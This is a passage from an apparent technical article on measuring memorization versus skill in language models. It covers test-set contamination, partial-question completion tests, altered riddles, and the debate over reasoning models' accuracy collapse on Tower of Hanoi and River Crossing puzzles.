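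The success on eight-person puzzles is good evidence of skill that carries over to a larger size, but it is little evidence of skill on other kinds of task. The flat LiMem is weaker evidence than it seems, because p(1 − p) shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. For a model with the same accuracies on puzzles with three to seven people and no recall, LiMem would have fallen from about 0.12 to 0.08.

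### Recall without skill

Training on test items doesn't always produce skill. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, a collection of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference, but at around 100, accuracy jumped to near its ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, however, the models got at most 0.04% right. Because p is so close to zero, the recall estimate r is essentially the accuracy on the original problems.

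Wei and colleagues also found that contaminated examples did not help their models with minimal pairs, which are items that differ in a small but important way. The results on Knights and Knaves may differ because Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini already had broad abilities before they saw the puzzles, while the largest model that Schaeffer and colleagues trained had 344 million parameters. The tasks also differ, so these studies can't show which difference is responsible.

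Schaeffer and colleagues also found that recall depends on temperature. At the highest levels of contamination, raising it from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40. At higher temperatures, accuracy fell steeply as the solutions got longer, because a longer solution gives a model more chances to pick a token that departs from the memorized text. At low temperatures, length hardly mattered for heavily contaminated models. A tester who used solution length as the dimension could have plotted a convincing psychometric function for a model with almost no mathematical skill.

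### Measuring memory in bits

Accuracy shows whether a model can produce an answer, but not how much information it has stored. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures stored information in bits by treating the model as a text compressor. If a model gives the next token a probability q, an efficient code needs −log₂ q bits to record that token, so the better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits the text takes. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten.

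A model can predict a text well from general knowledge as well as from memory. The researchers give the example of a text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that can multiply could predict the digits without having seen them. They therefore separate generalization, which is information about the process that produces the data, from "unintended memorization", which is information about the particular dataset.

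An earlier version of *How much can language models memorize?* measured memory alone by training models on random sequences. One random sequence doesn't help predict another, so any bits a model saves in encoding the sequences must come from memory. The total saved grew with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (3.51 or 3.83, depending on the numerical precision of the training). The later version keeps the estimate of 3.6 and covers models from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters.

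The figure does not hold for every set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment on its own small models and found 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter, depending on how the line was fitted.

With ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorized until their capacity was full, after which unintended memorization decreased as the models began to generalize. The Knights and Knaves results suggest that a model can also learn a skill while it still has room to memorize. The answer to an eight-person puzzle contains eight bits, one per person, so 1,000 answers contain 8,000 bits. The model also has to store enough to tell the puzzles apart. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Earlier training had already used some of that capacity, but lack of room can hardly explain why the model got better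 at new puzzles.

### Memory and skill in the same network

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, trained one network on two tasks that can't be confused with each other. The first was to memorize 196,000 random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so the 63 tokens after the first contain 63 × 11 = 693 bits. Together the sequences contain about 136 million bits, which is one and a half times what a network of 25 million parameters should be able to hold.

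The other task was breadth-first search, which explores a graph, or network of connected points, in order of their distance from the start. Each prompt described a graph with 32 points, and the model had to list, in order, the connections the search follows. The researchers tested the model on 10,000 graphs it had not seen and counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was right.

After training on both tasks together, the model had stored 3.60 bits of the random sequences per parameter, the most it could hold by Morris and colleagues' estimate. It had also learned a general procedure, since it solved 93.25% of the new graphs and couldn't have memorized answers for graphs it had never seen. The random sequences contain no rule that could help with graphs, so this experiment separates recall from skill more cleanly than the puzzle study, where the same training items could improve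 both.

Later training on only one of the tasks damaged the other ability. When the model learned depth-first search, which follows each path as far as it can before turning back, it kept 54% of what it had memorized if the researchers updated only the parts that determine which earlier tokens to attend to, but 19% if they updated only the parts that carry information from those tokens. Including 1% of the old sequences in the depth-first training raised these figures to 80% and 76%. Learning new random sequences reduced the share of fully correct breadth-first searches to zero.

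Peng and colleagues point out that skill has no unit comparable to bits, so nobody can yet say how much of a network's capacity a procedure takes up. But their joint training experiments and the Knights and Knaves experiments both show that memorization and skill can grow together, so a high recall estimate on familiar items is no reason to expect a low threshold on new ones.

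## Estimating recall when the training data are hidden

When a model's training data are secret, a tester has to classify items as familiar or new using a proxy for exposure, such as how typical an item looks or whether the model can complete its text.

Wrong guesses shrink the difference between the two sets. Suppose a share m of the supposedly familiar items were not in the training data, and a share s of the supposedly new ones were. If the mislabelled items are otherwise like the rest, then

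measured gap = (1 − m − s) × true gap

If 30% of the items marked familiar are actually new (m = 0.3) and 10% of the items marked new are actually familiar (s = 0.1), true accuracies of 90% on familiar items and 60% on new ones would be measured as 81% and 63%. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 18, and the recall estimate would drop from 0.75 to 0.49. A stand-in can also create a gap when there is no recall, if the items it marks as familiar are easier for some other reason.

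### Asking the model for typical inputs

Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models*, had each model supply its own familiar items. Their benchmark, Scylla, has 20 tasks, nearly all on short lists of numbers. Seventeen fall into five bands, based on how fast a suitable algorithm's running time grows with the length of the list. The other three can be solved by methods from several bands, and the researchers used them to infer which method a model had applied.

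For each task, they asked the model to write random test inputs for a program that performs it. They typically collected at least 10,000 inputs, containing about 100,000 numbers. Most of the numbers were between 0 and 100, and most lists had 4 to 16 numbers. They treated these inputs as familiar. For the unfamiliar set, they used the same list lengths but drew numbers from 0 to 9,999, leaving out any that the model had produced. After removing invalid and duplicate items, they kept 256 in each set.

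They tested 28 models and gave each a score in every band:

S = A_OOD − max(0, A_ID − A_OOD)

A_ID is accuracy on the familiar ("in-distribution") items and A_OOD is accuracy on the unfamiliar ("out-of-distribution") ones. The table shows scores for GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Growth of running time | Tasks | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Find the smallest, largest or most common number | 0.997 | 1.000 |
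| N to N² | Sort, remove duplicates, find the k-th largest number or two numbers with a given sum | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| N² to N³ | Find three numbers whose sum is a given value, lies in a range or is a multiple of ten | 0.787 | 0.979 |
| N³ to N⁴ | The same with four numbers | 0.457 | 0.949 |
| 2ᴺ | The same with any subset; find the shortest round trip between cities | 0.238 | 0.680 |

A model's accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar items are more useful than the score S, which mixes skill with the gap between the two accuracies. GPT-4o's score of 0.457 could mean 46% accuracy on both sets, or 100% on familiar items and 73% on unfamiliar ones. The formula can also rank models in the wrong order, since a model that solves nothing scores 0, while one that solves 60% of the familiar items and 20% of the unfamiliar ones scores −0.2.

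For most models, the gap between the accuracies widened with each band up to a peak and then narrowed. Qi and colleagues call the band with the widest gap the model's "critical complexity" and interpret it as the point where the model relies most on memorization. GPT-4o's gap was widest in the fourth band and o1-mini's in the fifth, though o1-mini's gap was small throughout. The fifth band was the last, so the test can't show whether o1-mini's gap would have narrowed beyond it. Larger models generally peaked later than smaller ones.

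### Why a gap can peak without any change in memorization

Suppose unfamiliar numbers make every item harder by the same amount. The two psychometric functions then have the same shape, but one is shifted along the difficulty dimension. The table shows two falling logistic curves with a slope of 1 and thresholds one unit apart. Zero on the difficulty scale is the midpoint between the thresholds.

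| Difficulty | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Gap | Recall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 99% | 97% | 2 points | 0.63 |
| −1 | 82% | 62% | 20 points | 0.52 |
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 24 points | 0.39 |
| 1 | 38% | 18% | 20 points | 0.24 |
| 4 | 3% | 1% | 2 points | 0.02 |

The gap peaks in the middle because both curves are near 100% on easy items and near zero on hard ones, so a peak does not show that a model relies more on memory at that difficulty level. Two logistic curves with the same slope β and thresholds a distance d apart have a maximum gap of tanh(βd/4). The recall estimate, r = (f − p)/(1 − p), is also misleading here, because it falls steadily from 0.63 to 0.02 even though the effect of familiarity is the same at every difficulty level.

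The same argument explains why larger models peak later. If a model can handle harder tasks, both of its thresholds move towards the hard end, and the widest gap moves with them. Chance can also move the peak. With 256 items in each set, the gap averaged over three tasks has a standard error of up to about 2.5 points, so a small difference between neighbouring bands may be noise. GPT-4o mini peaked one band later than the larger GPT-4o, and Qi and colleagues tentatively attribute this to better training data.

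If the model recalled a fixed share of the answers, the floor of the curve would rise and the gap would stay wide on the hardest items. Scylla's gaps instead narrow after the peak, as expected if the curve shifted. This makes sense because Qi and colleagues took the items from fresh model output, so few of the exact lists and their answers are likely to have been in the training data. The model may instead be better at working with small numbers.

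To test whether the effect of familiarity changes with difficulty, a tester should compare log-odds instead of percentages. Two logistic curves with the same slope differ by the same amount in log-odds at every level (1 in the table). If the difference grows or shrinks by more than chance would explain, the curves have different shapes, though this comparison doesn't show why.

*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) assigns memorization scores to the tokens of a model's written reasoning instead of comparing two accuracy curves. The average score was 0.46 for applied mathematics and 0.38 for capitalizing words, but those tasks differ in much more than difficulty, so comparisons within a task are more informative. In applied mathematics, the score rose from 0.43 on ordinary items to 0.48 on rarer ones. Across tasks, correct answers had higher memorization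 scores than wrong ones on ordinary items, but lower scores on rare items. Memorized patterns may therefore help with common problems and cause errors on unusual ones.

### Larger numbers and short lists

Scylla's unfamiliar numbers may also be harder to compute with. Adding 7,679, 4,331 and 4,301 takes more digit-by-digit steps than adding 76, 43 and 30, so a model that had never memorized anything could still do worse on the unfamiliar set. A tester could check this with the tasks about multiples of ten, where only the last digit of each number matters. If the gap between the familiar and unfamiliar sets were much smaller there than on the tasks with a given sum, number size would be a more likely explanation than memorization. The tester could also compare common and rare numbers that have the same number of digits.

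The order of the bands is also uncertain. Running time describes how work grows on long lists, but Scylla's lists are short. For a list of eight numbers, N⁴ is 4,096 and 2ᴺ is 256, and 2ᴺ doesn't overtake N⁴ until the list has more than 16 numbers. Some tasks in the last band are easier than their counterparts in the band before. For example, one task asks for four numbers whose sum is a multiple of ten, and its counterpart in the last band accepts a subset of any size, so any solution to the first also solves the second.

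A model asked for examples may write small numbers because the request elicits simple ones, not because large numbers were rare in its training data. Each model is also tested on items based on its own examples, so two models' scores come from different tests.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested several generations of models on chess positions they had probably seen in training and on less familiar ones. The models played decently in familiar positions and much worse in unfamiliar ones. Reasoning reduced illegal and bad moves, but helped less in unfamiliar positions. The study reports that it could not fully separate the effects of tactical difficulty and distance from the training data, a problem similar to the one with Scylla's large numbers.

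### Plausible and implausible sentences

In the sentence "The cat that the dog chased meowed", one clause sits inside another. Each further clause adds a noun and a verb that the reader has to match. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, varied the number of inner clauses from one to six. At each level they used 30 plausible and 30 implausible sentences, such as the implausible "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". They asked six questions about every noun in every sentence, 9,720 in all.

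Here the familiarity comes from how words are paired. Training text often mentions dogs chasing cats and hardly ever mentions elephants neighing, but sentences with several nested clauses are rare, so the training data probably include few of the test sentences. The gap therefore measures reliance on general knowledge of the world rather than memorization of particular items. This effect resembles GPT-4's tendency to turn a partly decoded cipher into the most likely words.

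Madhusudan and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Without extended reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% on sentences with one clause to between 24% and 52% on sentences with six. Averaged over models and questions, the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences was small with one or two clauses and exceeded 9 points with six. The researchers emphasize a larger figure, a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude, but this is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, in which Claude's average gap is about 8 points.

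Nearly all of Claude's gap came from the simplest questions, which ask who did what.

| Inner clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 17.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 34.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 32.9 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 37.9 | 1.7 |

Claude's threshold is just above five clauses for implausible sentences and somewhere above six for plausible ones. The data therefore set only a minimum for the threshold shift, which is a little under one clause.

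The gap grows tenfold in percentage points, but in log-odds it is about the same at one clause as at six. The one-clause value is unreliable because Claude missed only about one in 120 of the plausible questions. The rise in the log-odds gap from 0.5 to 1.8 between two and four clauses is better evidence that plausibility matters more in harder sentences, since two logistic curves a fixed distance apart would not produce it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because each level has only 30 sentences of each kind and answers about the same sentence tend to agree.

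On questions about the consequences of an action, the three models scored 20.4% with implausible sentences and 14.8% with plausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations led the models to wrong answers. Combining all the questions into one curve would hide these differences.

The two sets of sentences differ in more than plausibility. GPT-4 wrote the plausible ones, often with short verbs such as *saw* and *chased*. A program built the implausible ones from a list of distinctive actions such as *took food orders from*. In nested sentences the verbs come one after another at the end, so longer phrases make it harder to tell where one verb stops and the next begins, and each added clause makes this worse. The longer phrases alone could widen the gap.

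Madhusudan and colleagues argue that finding enough implausible actions for the same nouns would be too difficult. But their program makes a sentence implausible by giving each noun an action that belongs to another noun in the same sentence. Undoing the swap would produce a plausible sentence from almost the same words, such as "The horse that the elephant trumpeted at neighed." Comparing such pairs would remove most of the difference in vocabulary.

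Reasoning narrowed the gap by very different amounts across models. On the same simple questions at six clauses, the gap shrank from 37.9 points to 2.7 for Claude and from 21.9 to 10.1 for Gemini. For DeepSeek, it was 25.5 points with V3 and 20.7 with R1, the company's reasoning model. The researchers also tested 24 volunteers on sentences with up to four clauses, but only three people read each sentence, too few to show whether plausibility affects people in the same way.

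*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) raises the difficulty more cleanly, by keeping the sentences the same and adding an arithmetic task. When the correct answer was "yes", the extra task widened the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences for every model, mainly by lowering accuracy on the implausible ones. Larger numbers also seemed to add to the load, which supports the objection to Scylla's four-digit numbers.

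### Showing only part of a question

A more direct test of exposure is to show the model the beginning of a question and see whether it can write the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with 40%, 60% and 80% of each question. Their results give a psychometric function for recall of the question's text, with the share shown as the stimulus dimension.

They compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems. As a control, they used a version of LiveMathBench, another mathematics test, that came out after both models. The table shows how often each model completed questions word for word.

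| Model | Test | 40% shown | 60% shown | 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 39.2% | 54.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 0.6% | 3.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed to see about the first 54% of each MATH-500 question to complete half of the questions exactly. Skill at mathematics can't explain this, because many different questions could follow the same opening. The model did worse at completing LiveMathBench questions, which is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in the model's training data.

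The guess rate rises as the model sees more of the problem, since a short, formulaic ending is easy to predict. Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed five of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after the model's release, when it saw 80% of the text, and none when it saw 60%. A tester therefore needs new questions as a control at each percentage, preferably in the same style as the familiar ones.

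Wu and colleagues also checked whether the model's final answers were correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 72.2% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when given the full text and 41.2% when given only 40% of it. It could hardly have solved that many from less than half of the wording, so it must have recalled the missing text or the answer. In one published example, it completed the question and then worked through a solution. The result therefore shows that the model remembered questions, but it may have calculated some of the answers.

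The comparison with Llama is less useful for answers than for completions. Wu and colleagues contrast Qwen's 53.6% accuracy with Llama's 2.4% when the models were given 60% of the text. But Llama answered only 1.6% correctly with the full question, so its accuracy could hardly fall. The instruction-tuned versions make a fairer comparison. When the prompt was cut from the whole question to 40% of it, Llama's accuracy dropped from 43.6% to 7.4% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 83.6% to 16.0%, so both kept a little under a fifth of their original accuracy.

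Tuning a model for conversation can hide recall. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of the questions exactly, but the conversational version completed only 7.4%. The conversational version probably retains most of the questions the base version memorized, but is more likely to respond to an incomplete question than to continue it. Nearly all commercial models have had such tuning, so a low completion rate doesn't show that the questions were absent from their training data.

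A related method hides one element of a question, such as an option in a multiple-choice test, and asks the model to restore it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) uses this method and cites earlier results in which leading commercial models restored missing options from MMLU, a broad exam for language models, far more often than chance. Hiding a wrong option tests recall particularly well, because solving the problem doesn't reveal which wrong answers the exam's writers chose.

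### Generated arithmetic as a control

Wu and colleagues wrote a generator called RandomCalculation to test skill on items that could not have been in the models' training data. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions that take 1 to 20 steps to evaluate. The dataset has 1,000 expressions for each number of steps.

With their standard chat format, the Qwen2.5 models performed gradually worse as the number of steps grew. Without it, their performance peaked at three steps and then declined. Wu and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the models had not memorized the items. The items' random construction is better evidence of this, because accuracy based on recall can decline too. Some one-step sums probably appeared in the training data, so the easiest level may not be entirely new.

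The answers often run to many decimal places, so a tester has to decide how close is close enough before calculating a threshold. For training, Wu and colleagues gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 10, an answer of 10.1 scores about 0.95 and an answer of 11 scores 0.45.

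They used the generator to investigate why reinforcement learning had improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. On RandomCalculation, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorized answers. But the model could have gained more than 20 points on MATH-500 just by getting used to the chat format, since before this training it scored 50.6% with that format and 72.2% without it. Competition problems and long sums also require different skills. The completion rates are therefore stronger evidence of contamination than the training results.

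### Known riddles and literal look-alikes

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) combined the completion test with altered items. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the trick no longer applied. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. The pairs resemble the original and altered puzzles used for the LiMem score, except that the researchers did not know which riddles were in the models' training data.

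Nine models answered every item ten times. On average, they got 84.9% of the riddles right but 50.7% of the look-alikes. A hundred people got 50.5% of the riddles right and 80.5% of the look-alikes. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to look-alikes, the models had looked for a trick.

This pattern alone doesn't prove that the models remembered particular riddles, because they might have learned that questions of this kind usually contain a trick. To test for memory of individual riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Asking explicitly may partly overcome the tendency of conversational models not to continue a text. In a pilot, 20% was often too little to identify the riddle, while at 60% much of the remaining text was a stock question such as "How is that possible?". For five of the nine models, the table shows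 the share of riddles completed almost exactly.

| Model | Near-exact completions | Riddles correct | Look-alikes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that completed more riddles also answered more of them correctly (rank correlation 0.88), but more capable models might do better at both. The researchers therefore also examined individual riddles, using a statistical model that accounts for each language model's overall accuracy and each riddle's difficulty. When a language model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of answering that riddle correctly were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of answering the look-alike correctly were 0.76 times as high. Starting from the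 average accuracies, this would raise success on the riddle from 85% to 89% and lower success on the look-alike from 51% to 44%.

General ability should help with both the originals and the look-alikes, so it doesn't easily explain effects in opposite directions. A general habit of looking for tricks could hurt performance on look-alikes, but it would not by itself hurt more when the model remembers the original better. Memory of specific riddles explains both effects, though the size of these effects is uncertain because there were only 30 riddles.

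A model that has memorized a riddle doesn't necessarily repeat the riddle's answer when given a look-alike. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same share of riddles, but Gemini got 86% of the look-alikes right and Claude got 35%. None of the nine models used extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that do.

The study also lacks newly written riddles that depend on a trick. Without them, nobody can tell how much of the 85% comes from recall rather than skill at solving riddles. The look-alikes can't fill this role because they require a different kind of answer. A tester could write new trick riddles, check that models can't complete them from their openings, and use accuracy on them as p in the recall estimate. To measure thresholds too, the tester would need to find a property that makes riddles harder in controlled steps.

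## When the threshold comes from the test and not from the model

A model's accuracy can fall because the items get harder, but also because the answers exceed the output limit, some items have no solution, or one wrong move in hundreds counts as total failure. The fitted curve looks much the same in every case. In June 2025, a paper from Apple started a public dispute over how to interpret such a fall.

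### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) wanted a test with adjustable difficulty and little risk of contamination, so they chose four puzzles, each with a size N, for *The Illusion of Thinking*.

| Puzzle | N | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | Move a stack from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, with no disk ever on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 moves |
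| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour | Swap the red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Pairs of actors and agents | Cross in a small boat, with no actor near another agent unless their own is present | 11 crossings for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to N |

They tested o3-mini and compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its standard model V3. Each model answered about 25 times at each puzzle size. A program carried out the moves it listed and gave credit only if every move was legal and the last one completed the puzzle.

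On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and every model scored zero on large ones. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the size where their scores collapsed they wrote less, even though they were mostly far below their token limits. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models don't develop reasoning that generalizes beyond a certain complexity.

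The test has only one item at each level, because N fixes both the starting position and the goal, so the 25 answers are repeated answers to a single item. The items also aren't new. Shojaee and colleagues say that standard methods for solving these puzzles are probably in the training data.

### Whether the answers fit

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models had reached their token limit. The first version of this comment, most of which Claude Opus wrote, assumed that a model had to write out all its moves so far at every step. That takes about 5 × (2ᴺ)² tokens for N disks, so a 64,000-token limit would stop a model at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed.

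Readers pointed out that models write the list of moves only once, at about ten tokens per move. A solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the token limit, while one for 13 takes about 82,000, which doesn't. Most models collapsed before nine disks, though a solution for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen's revised version therefore makes a weaker claim, that models stop early by choice. Its main evidence is an answer posted online that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

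Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also put the limit at about 13 disks and say that this matches the reported failures, but those failures began at seven or eight disks.

Shojaee and colleagues later removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and answered the objection in an appendix. The first wrong move typically came around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks, and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight. A list cut off by the token limit would be correct up to the point where it stopped, so these early errors are good evidence that the limit didn't cause the collapse. They are weaker evidence against early stopping. To settle that, a tester would count illegal moves separately from lists that are correct but unfinished.

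In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) removed the need for long answers by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a limited number of moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks onwards. In a second version, two copies of the model took turns. The two copies struggled from four disks onwards, mostly by making legal moves that led back to earlier positions.

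An eight-disk run of the puzzle still needed at least 255 correct moves when the work was split into short requests. If the chance of a wrong move stays the same, splitting the work doesn't change the chance of a perfect run. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues therefore aren't justified in concluding that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle and not in the length of the answer.

### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

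River Crossing with N pairs and a boat that holds k people has a solution only when k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A three-seat boat can therefore carry at most five pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for six or more pairs and marked every answer wrong. Their revised paper leaves these puzzles out.

The mistake was serious, but it didn't cause the collapse. Accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs, where the puzzle has a solution, and the impossible puzzles only lengthened the flat end of the curve. A less obvious flaw is that the boat grows from two seats to three when the puzzle goes from three pairs to four, so the number of pairs isn't the only thing that changes between levels.

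Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with only solvable puzzles, again with ten trials each. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, which needs almost 200 crossings. It did worst with four and especially five pairs in a three-seat boat. Dellibarda Varela's team blames the earlier failures on the impossible puzzles, but Shojaee and colleagues' models had also failed on solvable puzzles with a two-seat boat, which can get up to three pairs across. Gemini did well on these, so the difference must come from the models or the set-up.

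Lawsen says that models lost marks for correctly recognizing that a puzzle was impossible. But Khan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini, working without tools, sometimes called solvable puzzles "logically impossible", so a solver is still needed to check whether a puzzle can be solved.

### Longer solutions are not always harder

The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy. One couple can stay with the boat and ferry the others across one couple at a time, which takes 99 trips over and 98 back. Every round trip is the same, so adding pairs lengthens the answer without adding a new decision. The puzzle with five pairs and a three-seat boat has a much shorter solution, but few sequences work and the model has to search for one. A curve of accuracy against N would mix the effects of solution length and search difficulty.

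Lawsen makes a similar point about the other puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives each move. In Blocks World, the model has to choose among many possible moves. The original prompt also asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution, although the grading program accepted any valid one. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest.

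Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. They suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing, which would make the difference an effect of memory. But River Crossing also needs a search and the Tower of Hanoi doesn't, so the comparison can't show that. A tester could instead keep the puzzle the same and change its wording. River Crossing is an old puzzle, usually told about jealous husbands and their wives. If a model did much better with husbands and wives than with the paper's actors and agents, familiarity would be a likely reason.

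### Small errors over hundreds of moves

By the per-step formula for long tasks, a model with a constant error rate ε per move solves a puzzle with N disks with probability

P(N) = (1 − ε)^(2ᴺ − 1)

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | over 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 1% | 60% | 95% |
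| 10 | 1,023 | 0% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

At 99.9% accuracy per move, the model solves the puzzle about three times in four with eight disks and almost never with 12, although it uses the same method throughout. Khan and colleagues make the same argument and calculate that even 99.99% accuracy gives a 44% chance of solving the puzzle with 13 disks.

The thresholds for the three columns are 6.1, 9.4 and 12.8 disks. Reducing errors to a tenth raises the threshold by only about 3.3 disks, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Measuring the threshold in disks therefore makes large differences in reliability look small.

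The formula also fits the early first errors that Shojaee and colleagues cited in reply to the output-limit objection. A model with a steady 1% error rate per move will, on average, make its first mistake at about move 100 of a long solution.

But accuracy fell more steeply than this formula predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If its accuracy there was 95%, a constant error rate would give 66% with eight disks, but its accuracy collapsed at that point.

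Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a curve that falls faster. They assume that small errors accumulate in the mechanism a model uses to pick out relevant earlier tokens. The size of the accumulated error grows in proportion to the length c of the task, and the model writes a wrong token once the error passes a limit. This gives an accuracy of

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

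where γ is the lower incomplete gamma function, Γ is the gamma function, r is a noise rate and q is roughly the number of directions in which the model could go wrong. When q is 2, the formula becomes

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

If this simpler curve passes through 95% at 31 moves (five disks), it falls to 4% at 255 moves (eight disks). It therefore reproduces a steep drop without any change of method.

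Raju and Netrapalli tested their theory on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They always used ten disks and varied the length of the answer by asking for only the first c moves. They labelled the disks in random order to stop models from reciting a memorized solution, and gave a rule for finding the next move. They usually collected 200 answers per length. Accuracy still collapsed, and their curve fitted it well, but they report that a constant error rate did not.

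A version of the proposed explanation in which errors accumulate more slowly fitted about as well, so a good fit doesn't prove the explanation. But the experiment shows that a model's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse when the model doesn't have to find a method and is unlikely to be reciting a memorized answer.

Accumulated slips are a less convincing explanation for failures on the shorter puzzles. A model would have to get about one move in four wrong to fail an 11-move River Crossing puzzle 95% of the time. With an error rate that high, the model is more likely to be choosing bad moves than copying good ones carelessly.

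Shojaee and colleagues also set the temperature to zero for DeepSeek R1, to check whether random sampling caused the failures. The model still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine, which rules out randomness as the main cause. In Blocks World, the same change lowered the same model's threshold from 30 blocks to four. R1 had solved the four-block puzzle 44% of the time at the normal temperature. Each level has only one puzzle, and at temperature zero the model's answers barely vary, so a single wrong answer can turn 44% into zero.

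### Following a long procedure as a skill

Shojaee and colleagues gave models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, and accuracy collapsed at about the same point as without it. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the method. Critics replied that the models already knew the algorithm, so giving it to them couldn't help.

To answer them, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no improvement. But the algorithm they supplied for it was to try every possible move and back up from dead ends. The model still had to do the whole search, so this test doesn't separate finding a solution from carrying it out.

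*LEAD* (2026) separates the two more directly. It supplies the best strategy for both puzzles and uses a structured format that distinguishes choosing the wrong move from recording a move's result incorrectly.

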